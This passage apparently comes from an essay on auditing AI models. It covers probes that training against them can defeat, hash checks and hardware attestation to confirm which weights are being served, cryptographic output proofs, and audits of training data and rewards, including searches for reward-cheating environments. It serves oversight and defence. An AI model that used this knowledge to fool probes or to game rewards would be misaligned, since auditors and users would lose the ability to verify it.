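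Secret prompts are also not enough if the company knows the probe, because training a model against a frozen probe can stop that probe from working, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reported. At each check, an auditor should therefore fit some new probes on examples the company has not seen and compare their results with those of the old probes. A large difference would be a reason for a targeted audit, even if the model had passed with the old probes.

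### Proving which weights are running

The scheme relies on hashes, but API users cannot compute a hash to check what the company is serving. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify that the system in use, including its settings, matches the one they evaluated.

An auditor inside the company can check for changed weights by picking servers at random, computing the hash of the weights each has loaded, and comparing it with the hash of the audited weights. If a tenth of the servers were running different weights, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them in 29 random checks. The checks have to be unannounced, and the auditor needs an independent way to know that the list of servers is complete.

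Hardware attestation would let outsiders check, without a site visit, that a server has loaded the audited weights. A security component in the server's processor computes a hash of the program that loads the model and signs it with a key that the company can't read. That program then computes a hash of the weights and includes it in a signed statement. A user compares this hash with the one in the audit report. Users would have to trust the chip maker instead of the AI company. The signed statement also proves only what one server has loaded, so it has to be linked to the answer the user received. Otherwise, a router could send the request to a different server.

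Chauvin and colleagues describe zkLLM, a cryptographic method for proving that a particular model generated a particular output. Generating a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes several minutes, which is far too slow for a chatbot. A newer method, TOPLOC, needs much less computation but still requires the provider's cooperation.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels out of reach for now, for technical and organisational reasons. In the meantime, naming the audited snapshot and allowing random checks would give outsiders much better evidence than a product name does.

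### Auditing the training process

When snapshots change too often for anyone to examine each one, auditors can examine how the company makes them. At Cursor, for example, an auditor could study the data, the rewards and the training environments, and audit again when any of them changes.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for safety cases for frontier training runs. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that people and AI agents would review the data, and agents would look for environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case would write a dissenting report on the case's weaknesses. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Auditors would have enough access to verify the claims.

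Under the guidelines, a newly discovered problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, would also trigger OpenAI's plan to pause all affected training runs. This is stricter than most rules for released models, which usually let the company keep serving the old version while it investigates. OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

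A review of the training process would have revealed the thumbs-up reward before OpenAI began training the April 2025 update. The reviewers might not have predicted the result, because the problem came from a combination of changes. An auditor can use training records to judge which new goals are plausible, but someone still has to examine the finished weights to find out whether the model acquired them.
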